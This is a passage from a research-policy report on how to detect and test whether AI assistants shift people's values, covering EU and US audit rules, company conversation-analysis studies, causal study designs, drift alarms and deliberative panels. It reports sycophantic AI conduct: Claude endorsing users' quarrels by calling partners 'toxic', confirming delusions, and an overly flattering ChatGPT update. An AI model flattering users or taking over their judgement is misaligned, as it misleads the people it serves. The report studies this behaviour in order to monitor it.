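| 37 | Independent auditors must check at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense, whether it has met its duties | Checks compliance, not what users come to value |
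| 40(4) | Researchers whom regulators have vetted can request data to study systemic risks and the measures against them | Could open up records that no outside test can produce |
| 40(12) | Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can obtain publicly accessible data | Useful for public material, but not for private conversations |

The law does not name gradual change in values as a systemic risk, so a researcher would have to connect a data request to a risk that it does name. A study of whether ChatGPT narrows the range of political arguments people meet could come under civic discourse, but it would be harder to justify a study of whether it makes people care more about success. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch offers a precedent for using Article 40(4) with its investigation into whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by diverting readers from news sites.

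It is also unclear how far the designation covers ordinary chat. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of that function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. On a narrow reading, if ChatGPT gives advice about a job offer without looking anything up, the new duties would not cover that advice. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messaging.

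Article 34 of the DSA also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Even if it does not, they argue, the risk assessment should examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information. The Commission has not settled the question, and its response to OpenAI's first risk assessment may be the first real indication of its view. A programme that wants data on personal advice should not assume that the DSA will provide it.

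### Audit duties in the United States

As of early December 2026, no reported American law or public commitment appears to require an audit of how assistants affect people's values. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, concern companies' internal controls.

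State laws concentrate on severe safety risks. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but those audits do not begin until 2028. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A slow change in the advice AI assistants give to millions of people would probably not count as an incident under any of these laws, so a developer could comply with all of them without measuring such changes.

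## What AI companies can learn from their own conversation records

A company can look for slow changes in its assistant's advice without being legally required to, because it already holds the conversations. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. An outside auditor has to make up questions or ask volunteers for their chats, while the company has what people actually asked, what the assistant replied with its memory and web search switched on, and which version of the model wrote the reply.

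Sample size matters most for rare problems. Suppose a worrying pattern occurs in 1 conversation in 2,100. The AI Observatory, an independent collection of 24,521 conversations described by the journalist Eileen Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, would contain about 12 examples. The 138,231 donated ChatGPT conversations would contain about 66. A company that sampled 1.5 million conversations would have about 700, enough to see whether the pattern was more common in some topics than in others.

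### Sorting conversations without reading them

People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and marriages, so a company can't simply hand its records to researchers. Anthropic's solution is a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see only totals and short descriptions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

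1. A model reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the closest ones.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
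5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. When the researchers ran the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it identified the right category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

That test covered topics, which are fairly easy to recognise. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the accuracy figures do not apply to judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Anthropic also says that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Anyone tracking change should therefore ask questions with a fixed set of answers and count the results, and use the groups only to see what sort of conversations produced each count.

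The system offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from one set of released results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy with invented medical chats and found that layered protections of this kind can leak private details. They doubt that the Imperial audit ruled this out.

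### Which values an assistant expresses

Huang, Durmus and colleagues used the same approach in *Values in the Wild* (2025) to record the values Claude expressed. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each reply, including implied ones. For example, if a user complained that their job did not suit them and Claude suggested using it to build new skills, the reply would count as valuing professional growth.

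The list came to 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent), which are closer to standards of good service than to the broad goals on Schwartz's circle. The breakdown by task is more useful for studying drift. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up unusually often in relationship advice. A company could count every month how often its career advice appeals to professional growth and how often it appeals to family. If appeals to professional growth rose while users kept asking the same kinds of question, the advice would have become more career-minded.

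Claude supported the user's values in about 43 percent of conversations, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 5.4 percent. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. This mirroring could strengthen users' existing priorities, but the method does not record whether Claude or the user raised the value first.

Small changes to the question put to the model also change the results. When the model listed the values that users had explicitly stated, it found some in 45 percent of conversations. When it judged how Claude had responded to users' values, it identified user values in 64 percent. A company that switched from one question to the other would see a large increase even if the conversations had not changed. Using Claude to judge Claude's responses is also risky, because a model that treats salary as an obvious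 consideration may not notice that mentioning it expresses a value.

Other companies have published studies of how people use their assistants, though these reveal less about values. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes one by the economist David Deming and economists at OpenAI, who analysed anonymised ChatGPT messages. Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025) reports that the share of ChatGPT conversations about private matters had grown from half to 70 percent, and that the largest use was personally tailored advice and instructions. Microsoft has studied about 200,000 Copilot conversations, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), and Deming's *I read the AI usage reports* also covers studies from Google. Because the OpenAI and Microsoft studies sort conversations by task, they can show that a slant in personal advice would reach many people, but not whether the advice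 is slanted.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's judgement. They started with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from none to severe on three kinds of possible distortion. Anthropic's summary gives the frequencies.

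| Possible distortion | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Of reality | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Of value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Of action | The user hands over many decisions and actions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

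In a typical value-judgement case, a user asks whether they are in the wrong in a quarrel with their partner, Claude calls the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and the user accepts this. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict. Anthropic concludes that users voluntarily gave up their judgement and that Claude went along with it instead of turning the question back to them.

These figures measure the potential for distortion and don't show that anyone's values changed. A user may ask for a verdict and then ignore it, or agree with it for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, signs of distorted action in 0.018 percent, and no signs of distorted value judgement. The last result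 is only weak evidence that value judgements aren't being distorted, because a user would have had to notice the change and mention it in the same conversation.

The study would also miss the kind of influence that Rahman and colleagues found. A reply about the job offer that focused on salary would probably have been rated "none", as long as it offered several perspectives and no verdict. So the 1 in 2,100 figure estimates how often people openly hand over their moral judgement, but it is of little use for estimating how often an assistant shifts someone's priorities.

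The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, strong attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an authority over oneself in 1 in 3,900. Potential distortion was generally more common where these factors were more severe. The figure for dependence probably underestimates how many users are dependent, because dependence is mainly visible in a single conversation when the user talks about it, and someone who asks Claude about every decision in separate chats may never be counted.

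### What users' ratings reveal

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave high ratings. The paper also reports low ratings for distorted value judgements, but this result deserves little weight because the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test the classifier that detects them.

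A company that trains its models on such ratings could end up rewarding replies that people later regret. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025, when it had to withdraw an overly flattering update to ChatGPT. Companies use preference models, which predict the replies people will like, to help train their assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into distorting replies. Using the model to choose replies did not much change how common the distorting ones were. Outsiders could not have run this test because they have no access to the preference model.

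The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause. The rate also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift toward those subjects does not fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. When a model makes fewer basic errors, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. The researchers say they cannot separate these explanations.

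Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study had to use rated ones. A company that wants a long record without keeping private chats should ask the same questions about a random sample of conversations every month and save the totals before deleting the conversations.

### Rare cases and false alarms

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of the cases it flags can be wrong even if it is nearly always right overall. Suppose that 1 conversation in 2,100 is a true case, and that the classifier catches every true case but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The table shows what happens in 2.1 million conversations, and how the flags would change in two situations.

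| Situation | True cases | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,099 | 3,099 | 32% |
| True cases double | 2,000 | 2,098 | 4,098 | 49% |
| False alarms rise to 0.15 percent | 1,000 | 3,149 | 4,149 | 24% |

Only about a third of the flags are correct at the start. The other two rows matter more for detecting a trend. If the real problem doubles, the number of flags rises by about a third, but a tiny change in the classifier's error rate has the same effect. That could happen if people start using the assistant for a new kind of fiction that the classifier mistakes for real distress. We can't tell from the totals alone whether the problem or the error rate has changed.

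*Who's in Charge?* reports that its classifier flagged 1 in 2,100 conversations, but nobody has measured how many of those flags were false. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of conversations, so its false-alarm rate must be lower than that, but a rate of 0.024 percent would be enough to make half the flags wrong. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error that occurs once in several thousand. In a test on rated chats, the first filter also missed about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

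Hand-checking the flags is much more efficient than hand-checking ordinary conversations. If people reviewed 400 randomly chosen flags, they could estimate to within about 5 percentage points what share are correct. They would need users' permission to read those conversations and would have to repeat the check regularly, because the share can change.

### What the records leave out

A company sees only what happens on its own service. Someone may ask Claude about a job offer, get a second opinion from ChatGPT and then talk it over with their partner for a week. Anthropic's records would contain the conversation with Claude but not what the person decided. If the same person stopped using Claude, Anthropic could not tell from its records whether they had gone back to asking friends or had switched to another assistant.

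Companies also have no conversation records from before their product existed. Even a complete history covers only people who had already decided to ask an AI, and it shows what they asked about, which may have little to do with what they value. A rise in questions about getting promoted could mean that users have become more ambitious, that more ambitious people have joined, or that employers are cutting jobs.

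Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, although drift would develop over many conversations. Following the same accounts for months would help detect it but make privacy harder to protect. Anthropic draws a separate sample for each outside study and says it would have to reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported research that followed people over time.

### Who should check the company

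There are strong practical reasons to let companies monitor themselves. They can do it cheaply, spot rare patterns, connect a change to a particular model version within days, and correct what they find. *Who's in Charge?* was unflattering to Anthropic, which suggests that a company will sometimes publish an unwelcome result.

But the company also decides what to look for, which model does the judging and whether to share the results. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" companies' reports. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when it would serve the public. Companies also ask different questions with different methods, and Balayn (2026) describes the resulting picture of AI use as fragmented. A company could publish accurate studies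 for years without checking whether its AI's advice had become more career-minded.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could check their write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on misuse, but had no other say over what they published. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude a task with serious consequences, although they usually directed the work themselves.

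The researchers never saw the conversations, so they still depended on Anthropic's tool and on the company's account of how well it worked. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and it edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the descriptions in each study. It also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic may well have been right, but the Oxford group had no way to check. Anthropic warns that when Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and that agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy".

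For outside verification, researchers should therefore be able not just to submit questions but also to fix the questions and publication dates in advance, and to read a sample of flagged conversations whose users have agreed to it. EU law may eventually give vetted researchers some access to OpenAI's records, but companies could offer access voluntarily. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so OpenAI and Google could already run the same test. To make the results comparable, all three companies would have to use the same model as the judge and have people check the flags. Otherwise, an apparent difference between assistants might only reflect differences in how the classifiers flag conversations.

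## Working out whether AI is the cause and when to raise an alarm

Surveys, text archives, audits and company records can each reveal a change, but none can establish by itself that AI assistants caused it. For example, dependence on AI rose among the people whom Suh and colleagues followed for 14 months, but many other things happened to them in that time.

To test whether AI caused a shift in values, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can follow heavy and light users over time, or compare people with and without access when a launch, outage or ban affects only some of them. They can also run an experiment by encouraging use, pausing it, or keeping some users on an older version of an assistant.

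### Heavy and light users

A single survey is little help in working out whether AI is changing people's values. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which relates Americans' use of AI to their attitudes toward it, explains that such data can't show whether use shapes attitudes or attitudes lead people to use AI. Similarly, if a survey found that people who use assistants more are more ambitious, their ambition may have led them to use assistants more.

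If researchers question the same people repeatedly, they can compare changes instead of levels. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the users' change. If heavy users were always more ambitious by a fixed amount, that gap cancels out. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't observe this directly, but several earlier surveys can show whether the groups had been changing at the same rate.

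Even a year of follow-up may not establish whether AI use or the change in people came first. In the study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between heavier use at the start and lower well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and use at follow-up. The link was indirect, through use at follow-up, which they measured in the same survey as well-being. Companion chatbots may therefore have made people less happy, or unhappy people may have kept turning to them. A third survey would help distinguish these explanations.

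### Launches, outages and bans

Companies often launch a tool in some countries before others, so the countries still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied a tool on Change.org that drafts petitions. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. Before the tool appeared, petitions in all four countries had been changing in parallel. Relative to Australia, access lengthened the median petition by 54 words (49 percent) and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23 percent. Access did not help petitions attract signatures or comments. Longer texts can look more alike regardless of content, as Liu found on Reddit, so length may explain part of the rise in similarity.

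Australians could already use ChatGPT, so the study estimates the effect of adding a built-in tool, not of AI as a whole. It also measures the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it, and the researchers estimate that AI generated only a little over half of the petitions from people who had access. Because AI wrote much of the text, the results can't show whether petitioners themselves had come to think more alike.

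Change.org also tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude those weeks because they did not know which users had access. A company running such a trial usually knows who has access, so it could easily add a few questions about values.

Researchers can also study what changes when a ban removes access to an AI tool. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians lost access for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, both when the ban began and when it ended. If an effect appears when a ban begins and reverses when it ends, it is less likely to be a coincidence. But according to the paper, the countries may have different mixes of developers, which could bias the comparison.

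Two versions of another study of the ban reached very different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, but they measured output by new software releases, which are rare, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with one of more than 36,000 users over four working days. Less experienced programmers had become about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, while experienced ones showed no overall change. Because the conclusions depended on whom the researchers counted and what they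 measured, anyone who plans to use a ban to study values should choose the main outcome in advance.

The ban also didn't cut off all access to AI. Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. If many people in the "without AI" group still use AI, the comparison will underestimate AI's effect.

*AI and jobs* (2025) points out that natural experiments such as a sudden ban are more realistic than laboratory studies but often lack detailed data on individuals. The lack of data is a bigger problem for studies of values, because nothing records what people value the way GitHub automatically records programmers' work. A ban is useful to these studies only if surveys are already running in the affected country and its neighbours.

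An AI assistant outage of a few hours is unlikely to change anyone's values, but it could reveal dependence, because researchers can see who asks a colleague, who does the task alone and who waits. The closest work so far is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of how knowledge workers experienced losing access to language models.

### Encouraging or pausing use

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. In an encouragement design, researchers invite a random group to use an assistant, but everyone remains free to decide whether to use it. Suppose the invitation raises the share of users from 30 to 70 percent, and the invited group's average score on a measure of values is 0.02 SD higher than everyone else's. The invitation changed the behaviour of 40 percent of the group, so the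 effect on those people is 0.02 / 0.4, or 0.05 SD. This assumes that the invitation can affect values only by changing use.

The same arithmetic applies when a company randomly offers a tool that people may ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports such an experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Among workers who used the AI assistant because they had been offered it, customer dissatisfaction fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 35 percent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a study of social use that also encouraged people to use AI, asking 89 of them to chat with it in a social and emotional way for at least ten minutes a day. Their liking for time with other people grew during the study, but that growth could have other causes, so it needs to be compared with the change among people who weren't asked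 to chat.

Pausing use is more practical once most people already have an assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the pause ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

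The result is only moderately strong. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, and the first difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, though adjusting for this gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the pause at least once. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

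Pausing use of an AI tool also might not undo the effects of earlier use, as may have happened with X's algorithmic feed. If people's values are unchanged after a two-week pause, earlier use may still have shifted them.

### Keeping some users on an older version

In a holdout design, a company upgrades most users but keeps a random group on the previous version for a few months. If the new version gives more career-minded advice, researchers can survey both groups to see whether their values diverge. Holding back one user in a thousand on a service with 100 million users would give researchers a group of 100,000 people, far more than most surveys could recruit.

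The design can detect only differences between versions. If both versions lean toward career by the same amount, both groups will drift without diverging. The older version may also make more mistakes, so companies would have to fix security and safety problems for both groups. Velez and his co-authors ran a closely related experiment in which they secretly gave assistants different instructions, but no published study appears to have used a holdout to test for changes in broad values.

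| Design | Example | What the study examined |
|---|---|---|
| Following heavy and light users | Zhang and colleagues | Companionship and well-being |
| Staggered launch | Corpus and colleagues | Text and success of petitions |
| Ban | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Programmers' output |
| Loss of access, as in an outage | *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* | Workers' experiences without language models |
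| Random offer | *Generative AI in Action* | Customer service |
| Random pause | Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness and social contact |
| Older version | No published example found | None |

None of these studies measured broad values such as security or achievement. Teng and colleagues measured moral judgements in a randomised experiment, and Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities, but both tested conversations that the researchers had arranged. Almost no one has used these designs to study how months of ordinary AI use affect values.

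### When non-users change too

Suppose that over two years, self-enhancement scores rise by 0.12 SD among people who use AI assistants and by 0.08 SD among people who don't. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 SD.

That is correct only if AI had no effect on the non-users. But they work with users, read what users write and ask them for advice. Suppose half of the effect reaches non-users in this way. The background change plus the full effect is then 0.12, and the background change plus half the effect is 0.08. Half the effect is therefore 0.04 SD, so the full effect is 0.08 SD, twice the original estimate. In general,

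true effect = estimated effect / (1 − share of the effect that reaches non-users)

If three-quarters of the effect reached non-users, the true effect would be 0.16 SD, and scores would have fallen by 0.04 SD without AI. The survey results would be the same in all these cases, so researchers need other evidence about how much of AI's influence spreads to non-users.

This problem gets worse as more people adopt AI. A non-user hears mostly from other non-users when one person in ten uses an assistant, but when nine in ten do, nearly everyone around the non-user passes on some of the AI's influence. The gap between users and non-users can therefore shrink while the effect on society grows, and a programme that measured only the gap might wrongly report that AI's influence was fading.

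The comparison group of people who don't use AI is also shrinking. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. Zhao and colleagues warn that, for this reason, it will get harder to study what happens when people first adopt AI. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people still do not use generative AI, but many of them probably live in places too different from Britain or the United States for a close comparison.

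Even when everyone uses AI, researchers can ask randomly chosen people to stop for two weeks, but those people will still live among users. A pause therefore tests the effect of a person's own conversations with AI and largely misses the influence that reaches them through other people. Researchers can capture more of the total effect by assigning whole schools, workplaces or towns to get a tool at different times, because much of the spread between people then stays within each group. These studies need more participants because members of a group resemble each other.

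A programme therefore has to set up its comparisons before it needs them. It should recruit non-users and light users while they are still fairly common, and record their values and whom they ask for advice. It should also ask companies to randomise the order in which schools or regions receive new features. Bengio and colleagues suggest that field tests of AI could start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. If the order were random, a gradual release would also serve as an experiment.

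### An alarm for slow drift

Tests for cause are expensive, so a programme needs a rule for when a change justifies one. Several slightly high survey results in a row can be good evidence of a change even if none is convincing alone. Testing each quarter's survey against the baseline separately would miss this evidence because it ignores earlier quarters.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds such results together. It is a standard tool of industrial quality control, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains how it works. Each quarter, the team measures how far the average is above the baseline and divides this by the survey's usual error. It then updates a running total:

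new total = old total + reading − k, or 0 if the result is negative

The allowance k pulls the total back toward zero when values aren't shifting. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, h. A second total tracks falls in the same way. The best value of k is half the shift the team most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one survey error.

Suppose each quarterly average has a standard error of 0.02 SD, which takes about 2,500 respondents, and values drift upward by 0.01 SD a quarter. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, and ignoring random variation, the chart develops as follows.

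| Quarter | Distance from baseline | Reading, in units of error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 SD | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 SD | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.03 SD | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 SD | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.05 SD | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The chart signals at about the fifth quarter. If nothing is changing, it gives a false alarm about once in 168 quarters, or 42 years, according to *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS. A fresh test each quarter at the 5 percent level signals when a reading passes 1.96. This happens sooner, at about the fourth quarter, but the test gives a false alarm about once in 20 quarters, or five years.

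Part of this advantage comes from a stricter threshold. A quarterly test strict enough to give one false alarm in 168 quarters would also detect this steady drift after about five quarters. The chart is much better at catching a shift that stops growing. If values moved by 0.02 SD and stayed there, the chart would signal after about 8 quarters on average, compared with about 25 for the equally strict test. A single test is slightly faster at detecting sudden large jumps, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both.

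With annual surveys of the same size, the readings in this example would be 2 and 4, and the chart would signal at the second survey. That is three quarters later than with quarterly surveys, but it takes 5,000 interviews instead of 12,500, which is another reason to survey values only once a year.

### What the chart assumes

These figures assume that the team knows the baseline exactly, that the errors in different quarters are independent and follow a bell curve of constant width, and that the questions and sampling stay the same.

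The least realistic assumption is that the baseline is known. If the team estimates it from a single survey of 2,500 people, the estimate will be wrong by at least 0.02 SD about a third of the time. An error of 0.02 SD would make every later reading too high or too low by one unit and cut the average time to a false alarm from 168 quarters to about 8. Even an error of 0.005 SD would cut it to 74. Reducing the baseline's usual error to 0.005 SD would take about 40,000 respondents, which is another reason to reuse old survey questions that have many rounds of answers.

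Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, favour a "self-starting" chart, which updates its estimate of the baseline with every new reading. This keeps the false-alarm rate correct but is risky for slow drift, because the baseline gradually absorbs the change the chart is meant to detect. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) keeps the baseline fixed instead. The team resamples its baseline data many times to see how wrong the estimate could be, then raises the threshold until the chart would meet its false-alarm target in, say, 90 percent of cases.

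Errors in successive quarters are often correlated, especially in a panel, because the same people answer each time. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings can cut the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart only the prediction errors. Running more charts also produces more false alarms. Four independent charts, one for each group of values, would together give a false alarm about every ten years. The spread of answers needs a separate chart.

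An alarm shows only that readings have moved away from the baseline. AI-written answers can trigger it, and so can a recession.

### When the signals disagree

Surveys, texts, audits and company records fail in different ways, so how they disagree is informative. Averaging them into one index would lose that information.

| What moved | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | A cause other than AI, a long-standing slant in assistants, or AI-written answers | Which way the assistants' advice already leaned, and answers given in person |
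| Audits only | People ignore the advice, it is too early to see an effect, or users are moving in opposite directions | The spread of survey answers, and the next two waves |
| Language only | New vocabulary or more AI-written text | The reasons people give when speaking without AI |
| Company records only | Different users, different questions, or a change in the classifier's errors | A sample of flagged conversations, and answers to fixed questions |
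| Surveys and audits, in the same direction | Assistants may be contributing | A test for cause |

Even if an audit finds no change in the AI tools' advice, AI may still be the cause, because a long-standing slant can keep shifting users' values. The team should therefore check which way the advice leans as well as whether it has changed.

Two signals are much stronger evidence than one if they can't be wrong for the same reason. If two charts each give a false alarm once every 168 quarters, and those false alarms are independent, both charts will give one in the same calendar year less than once in a thousand years. But an online survey and an archive of web comments can move together only because AI has started to write both. An audit and face-to-face interviews are less likely to share a source of error, so their agreement should count for more.

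Timing can also help show whether AI caused a shift. Bourazas estimates the start of a shift as the first reading after the running total was last zero. If that date comes before the assistants' advice changed, the new advice can't have started the shift. If it comes soon afterwards, the team has a reason to run an experiment but can't yet conclude that the advice was the cause.

### Why heavy use is not itself a warning

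An alarm triggered by adoption figures, which are easy to collect, could go off when AI is empowering people. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that such figures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write code, people may have lost control over their work, or they may just be getting more done. A reader's reply compares empowering technology to a musical instrument, which lets people make music they could not produce with their voices alone.

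The objection also applies to tests for cause. If half of heavy users use assistants to explore options and the other half let assistants decide for them, the average effect of "heavy use" describes neither group. Zhao and colleagues found that how long people had had a ChatGPT account predicted how much a pause in AI use reduced their loneliness, but how much time they spent on AI each day did not.

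The post suggests interviewing users, asking whether they feel disempowered, and testing whether they approve AI decisions without examining them. To test this, researchers could ask panel members to review advice with an obvious flaw, such as a recommendation to accept a job that ignores the partner's illness, and count how many notice. According to another reply, such tests mostly catch the failures researchers expect and miss cases in which people notice a problem but have reasons not to act. Self-reports also have limits, but they can reveal effects that hours of use do not. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who had stopped using it for fourteen days felt more competent and more autonomous than the others two weeks after the pause ended, by 0.18 SD on each measure.

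### Naming thresholds and the body that must respond

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": early action against a risk may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk. A programme can make the dilemma more manageable by attaching modest duties to weak evidence and larger ones to strong evidence. For example:

- When one chart signals, the survey team checks the wording, the sample and the share of AI-written answers within a month.
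- When two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses agree, the programme publishes the finding and starts a test for cause.
- When that test supports AI as a cause and the shift exceeds 0.1 SD, or is smaller but would be hard to reverse, a named public body must take up the case.

The programme should publish these thresholds before it sees the results, because people who dislike a result can otherwise argue that the threshold was too low. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing their own risk thresholds. Revisions can be legitimate, since a first threshold is partly a guess, but the programme should explain them publicly and apply them only to data it has not yet collected.

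Early signals are easily lost if nobody is responsible for acting on them. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. The responsible body could be a regulator or a parliamentary committee, provided it is independent of both the companies and the survey team. It needs the power to request company records, money set aside for an experiment, and a deadline, perhaps 90 days, for publishing either a plan or its reasons for not acting.

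## Asking deliberative panels whether a change is one people endorse

Suppose a test for cause shows that AI assistants have made people care 0.1 SD more about personal success. The responsible public body still doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Some citizens will say that people have become more ambitious and are better off, and others that families have suffered. A bigger survey would measure this split more precisely, but most respondents would never have thought about where the change came from. To find out whether people endorse the change, someone has to tell them what caused it and give them time to consider the alternatives.

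A deliberative panel is a small group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who study evidence, discuss it and then give a judgement. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that works on such panels, counts more than 1,000 worldwide. In a citizens' assembly, the members write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, members don't have to agree, and each answers the same questions before and after deliberating. The poll is better for judging whether people endorse a shift in values, because it shows how many members accept the shift and how many changed their minds. An assembly is better at explaining the reasons for a verdict, so a panel using the poll could also write down its reasons after everyone has answered the final questionnaire.

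### The steps of a deliberative poll

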